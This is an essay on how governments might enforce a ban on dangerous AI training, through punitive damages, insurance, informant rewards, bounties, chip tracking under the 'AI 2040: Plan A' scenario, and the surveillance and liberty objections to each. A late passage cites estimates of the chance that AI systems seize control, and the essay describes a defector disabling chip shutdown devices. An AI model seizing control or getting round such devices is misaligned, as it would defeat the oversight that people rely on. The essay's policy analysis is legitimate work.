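In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposed letting courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. This would punish dangerous conduct before a catastrophe, since no court can collect damages after human extinction and no company could pay for a disaster on that scale.

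Suppose a company's conduct creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster, which is an average harm of $1 billion. The same conduct has a 1% chance of causing a lesser accident that reveals the danger. To make the company bear the full $1 billion on average, a court would have to award

$1 billion ÷ 1% = $100 billion

on top of compensation for the lesser accident. The largest companies might be able to pay this, but few others could. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, and the insurer would then have a reason to check how careful its client was.

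Damages for smaller accidents could make companies that operate openly more careful, without requiring legislators to decide which training runs are too dangerous. They would do little about secret projects, which won't buy insurance and may hide their accidents. If the first serious failure is the catastrophe, courts will have had no chance to award damages beforehand. Setting the right amount also requires a good estimate of the risk, which lawyers would have to argue over before a jury.

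### The best case for relying on deterrence

A ban can have a large effect without deterring everyone. Scher expects criminalization to cut total effort on frontier AI research to about 1–10% of its former level, because people and companies usually obey laws, banned research would probably become stigmatized, and investors would withdraw their money. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on how credible enforcement is.

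The number of people to deter is small. Estimates by Scher and colleagues range from a few thousand technical staff at the leading companies to tens of millions if every software engineer counts, and Scher considers tens of thousands reasonable. These people often have more well-paid alternatives than smugglers and drug dealers do, so a law that threatens to end their careers may be enough to deter most researchers.

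An ambitious secret project also has to hire, which exposes it. Scher suggests sting operations and false recruitment to catch researchers who are willing to join an illegal project and chip owners who are willing to supply one. Police could also pose as researchers looking for work. Suppose a project needs ten specialists and one in ten of the people it approaches is an undercover agent. The chance that it meets none is

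0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

so nearly two such projects in three would be caught while still hiring. The threat also works on honest-looking candidates, who can't tell whether an offer comes from a real project or the police.

If effort fell to 1 to 10% of its current level, progress would slow a great deal. If progress were proportional to effort, advances that now take a year would take 10 to 100 years. That would give safety researchers time, even if some people kept breaking the law. But a dangerous run could still happen, because the people who continued would be those least afraid of the law.

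The estimate supports making the research a crime more than it supports extreme sentences. Most of the fall in research would come from companies, universities and investors with much to lose, which would probably leave the field as readily under a threat of five years in prison as under a threat of life in prison. A researcher who isn't afraid of five years may not be afraid of twenty, for the same reasons that longer sentences have added little deterrence elsewhere.

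Automation could undermine the whole case for relying on penalties instead of monitoring. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share, and perhaps all, of AI research by the time any agreement comes into force. If AI tools made each remaining researcher ten times as productive, 10% of the former workforce would do as much as all of it did before. A project that needs only chips and software also has no staff to lose, no recruits who might be undercover agents and nobody to report it.

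Scher proposes keeping such tools from spreading. An agreement might, for example, limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and require the model to score below a set level on tests of AI research ability. It could also restrict chips in supervised data centres to approved models. Enforcing these rules means checking data, models and chips, and current tests can't reliably measure the limits of a model's abilities. Scher notes that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than the same monitoring of people.

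### Paying people to report training

Rewards for informants raise the chance of punishment without requiring officials to watch every computer. Scher's model for such rewards is the whistleblower programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.

In the earlier example of a laboratory with 30 employees, if each has a 2% chance of reporting it before the run finishes, the chance that at least one does is 45%, just enough to deter the founders. If each has a 5% chance, it rises to 79%. If the founders replace most of their staff with AI systems and keep only three people, each still with a 5% chance of reporting, it falls to 14%.

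In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say that whistleblower programmes are simple enough to use now, but that their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many accomplices a project has and how loyal they are. A project can recruit people likely to be loyal, such as friends, relatives and fellow believers. A secret government programme can isolate its staff and threaten their families, so Scher suggests that offers of asylum cover relatives.

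A percentage of the penalty is a small reward when the offender has little money. Someone who reports the laboratory might get up to $3 million if the state collected the entire $10 million. A friend who reports a researcher with $500,000 worth of chips would get at most $150,000, and lawyers might have to be paid first. Governments can solve this by paying informants a fixed sum from public funds. They should pay it for any report that arrives before the training run is complete, even if no fine follows, because an informant who waits for a bigger case may report too late.

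Large rewards for informers also tempt people to lie. In eighteenth-century England the state paid £40 for the conviction of a highway robber, and in the 1750s a gang led by Stephen MacDaniel was exposed for setting up young men to collect the money. Someone today could start a forbidden training run on a colleague's computer and report him, so investigators would need good evidence of who started a run as well as where it took place.

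The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a more radical scheme, fine-insured bounties. The law sets a fine for each crime, and private hunters collect a bounty when they prove in court that someone has committed it. Everybody must have an insurer that will pay any fine. The insurer decides how to deter its clients from crime, and may use higher premiums, surveillance or a contract under which the client accepts prison.

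Insurance could in principle deal with offenders who can't pay. Suppose the fine for training a forbidden model is $1 billion. A lone researcher doesn't have that much, but an insurer may. If the insurer estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance of having to pay the fine for a client in a given year, it must charge him $100,000 for that year to cover the risk. An ordinary customer whose chance is 1 in 10 million pays $100.

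People who own powerful graphics cards would have a strong reason to prove that their use is harmless, and insurers would probably offer discounts to anyone who let them record their computers' activity. Hanson's scheme would then bring monitoring back through private contracts, which might be too expensive for most owners to refuse. Competition between insurers could make this monitoring less intrusive than a government's. But if every insurer asked for the same access, people could have no court or legislature to complain to.

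A bounty hunter paid only for completed offences gains by letting a training run finish, so the law would have to pay at least as much for stopping one early. An insurer can't cover a catastrophe whose damages exceed its capital, so it will give too little weight to the worst outcomes unless the fine applies to every forbidden run, harmless or not.

### The monitoring in Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, relies on knowing where the chips are. Thomas Larsen, its lead author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread AI development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. The scenario runs year by year from 2027, and the United States and China make their deal in 2029. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, describes how the two governments find the chips:

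- Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare their purchases and sales, as do their suppliers, and analysts from many countries compare the lists.
- Within a year the governments account for the holdings of every company with more than 0.001% of the world's computing power, about 2,800 H100-equivalents.
- New training stops in the meantime. Existing models can keep running in data centres fitted with devices that check that nobody is training new ones.
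- About 1% of the computing power sold remains untraced. Satellites help to find half of it, and the governments offer cash and amnesty to people who come forward with the rest.

The often-repeated figure that 98.5% of chips would be tracked comes from Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Hamamoto points out that the plan's main text puts the hidden share at no more than about 1%. Both figures are projections for a future in which governments demand records and inspect buildings. Epoch AI, which has no such powers, has so far located far fewer chips.

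Plan A is designed mainly to stop governments and large companies from cheating. If 2,800 H100-equivalents are 0.001% of the total, the world has about 280 million, and a hidden 1% would be 2.8 million, enough for 175,000 of the largest clusters that the MIRI draft leaves unsupervised. A single company with just under 2,800 could do a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about four days. Such runs matter less under Plan A because the legal projects would be so much larger. Alexander reports an estimate that a government that hid 1.5% of its chips would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage.

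That estimate depends on hidden projects lacking good methods as well as chips. The plan makes almost all AI research public, so that outsiders can spot dangerous work and more companies can catch up. To limit how much this helps hidden projects, it has developers improve their models mainly with more computing power, since a government can switch off a data centre but can't recall a published idea. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning after release, everyone hears of it, and officials worry that it would help secret projects. The MIRI draft restricts the research instead, which keeps methods from spreading but requires police to investigate what researchers are working on.

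Plan A leaves existing phones and laptops alone. Scott Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that if consumer hardware production were on track to reach about twice its current level, governments might limit it through cap-and-trade. They would issue a fixed number of tradable permits for chips that could train AI. Manufacturers could sell as many chips as they liked if they redesigned them so that they couldn't be used for training. Alexander expects most manufacturers to do this, after which buyers would face neither a tax nor a limit.

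Limiting production doesn't prevent methods that get more from the devices people already have, and the computation needed for a given ability has been falling much faster than consumer hardware has been growing. Alexander accepts that governments can't enforce an agreement between rivals once academic hardware is enough to train a dangerous model, because anyone could hide a few scattered supercomputers. He thinks cheap measures can delay this, but preventing it altogether might take authoritarian methods or a general slowdown of the economy. The plan is to use the delay to make AI safe before that point.

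Plan A's authors put the chance that governments will carry it out at 3 to 15%, according to Hamamoto. One of them, Eli Lifland, estimates that the plan would have a 72% chance of preventing AI systems from seizing control, compared with 25% for an unrestrained race, though he says he is "very much not confident" in the exact figures. Rodriguez and Cox report that Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even under Plan A.

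A government could also break the deal openly, even after its chips have been found. The plan has China build new data centres in Canada and the United States build them in Mongolia, where the rival could easily reach them, so that a country that broke the agreement would lose its computing power. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that a delay of days in destroying the data centres could be fatal. The defector might have secretly disabled the shutdown devices in its chips and sent troops to guard the buildings.

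### The dispute over liberty

David Schneider-Joseph (thedavidsj) argues in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* that strict control over the world's computing power could itself lead to disaster. Whoever ran the controls would hold great power, because the controls have to be severe and computing is so important. He thinks that, with many democracies weakening, leaders could use that power to make their rule permanent. He believes the resulting society might be worse than having no future at all, and that this risk is probably greater than the one the controls are meant to prevent. The article discusses such proposals in general and doesn't mention Plan A.

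Supporters of control often compare AI chips to uranium. Schneider-Joseph answers that large quantities of uranium have two main uses, bombs and electricity, and that inspectors can monitor power stations without monitoring the people who use the electricity. AI chips have countless legitimate uses, so inspectors would have to examine everyone's use to find the dangerous ones. He spent months looking for a technical way to detect only dangerous uses while keeping the rest private, and concluded that there probably isn't one. He has advised the US government on chip export controls and still supports some export rules and identity checks on buyers.

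Alexander's essay in Astral Codex Ten replies to the general charge that Plan A would create a surveillance state. He expects its rules to move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of regulation to about the 95th, with little effect on anyone else. Factories, large buyers and data centres would register and accept inspections. He admits that the rules on addictive medicines, his usual comparison, cause doctors and patients a lot of aggravation and occasional severe shortages, but he doesn't think they have made the country a dictatorship.

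He also argues that doing nothing would concentrate power, because he expects that without a deal one company or government would win the race and control much of the economy. He reports a forecast that under Plan A, about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power by 2035. He concedes that a government could adopt the parts of the plan that concentrate power, such as its ban on training new models with public weights, and drop the parts that spread it.

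The comparison with medicines answers worries about registering chips better than it answers Schneider-Joseph's objection. A pharmacy record shows who bought a pill, but a record of what a chip did could show what its user was thinking about. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on LessWrong, makes this objection to Plan A itself, arguing that inspectors would have physical access to the data passing through the monitored chips at a time when most businesses, engineers and politicians would be working through AI.

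The plan does guarantee that some consumer systems will keep no record of conversations. But according to the critique, the guarantee covers only 100,000 H100-equivalents, while up to 100 billion could run without it, a ratio of one to a million. The critic adds that a government could drop the privacy rules and keep everything else. One of the plan's authors replied that the plan would still work with much more private computing and without the ban on public weights. He also thought most of the alternatives would lead to worse surveillance, because fewer companies and countries would have powerful AI and the public would know less about it.

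The disagreement might narrow if inspectors could check a computation without reading its contents. Baker and colleagues describe devices attached to chips that could compare the work done with the work declared and report only whether they match. They think states could build such a system, but expect that people could get around its technical parts until researchers solve a long list of problems. They would apply it only to projects that use thousands of chips for months, and would require several parties to approve any enforcement. The limit to large projects protects small users' privacy, but it also means the system wouldn't catch a researcher with 16 chips.

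Severe penalties without monitoring avoid these dangers but create a danger of selective prosecution. Suppose 100,000 people a year break a rule against certain kinds of AI research, and the authorities can prosecute 20 of them. Officials would choose which 20 face life in prison. They might choose the most dangerous offenders, or they might choose offenders who had criticized the government. Under the German radio decree, only the Gestapo could start a prosecution, which gave it the same kind of choice among millions of listeners.

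Vague rules give officials more choice over whom to punish. Scher leaves open which research an agreement should forbid, and warns that governments could misuse enforcement for political repression or to suppress legitimate work. Whether an ordinary experiment broke the rules might depend on who read the code.

Heavy sentences also pressure innocent people to plead guilty. Suppose an innocent owner of graphics cards faces twenty years and thinks there is a 20% chance that a jury will convict him. His expected sentence at trial is four years. If the prosecutor offers two years for a guilty plea, he has a reason to take it, just as innocent people accused of file sharing had a reason to settle.

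Courts can review decisions about whom to monitor more easily than decisions not to prosecute, which usually leave no public record. Governments could reduce the danger of selective prosecution by publishing their rules for bringing charges and having an outside judge approve each case. Scher suggests a similar safeguard for searches, in which an international judge, appointed with the consent of the country concerned, would have to approve the warrant.
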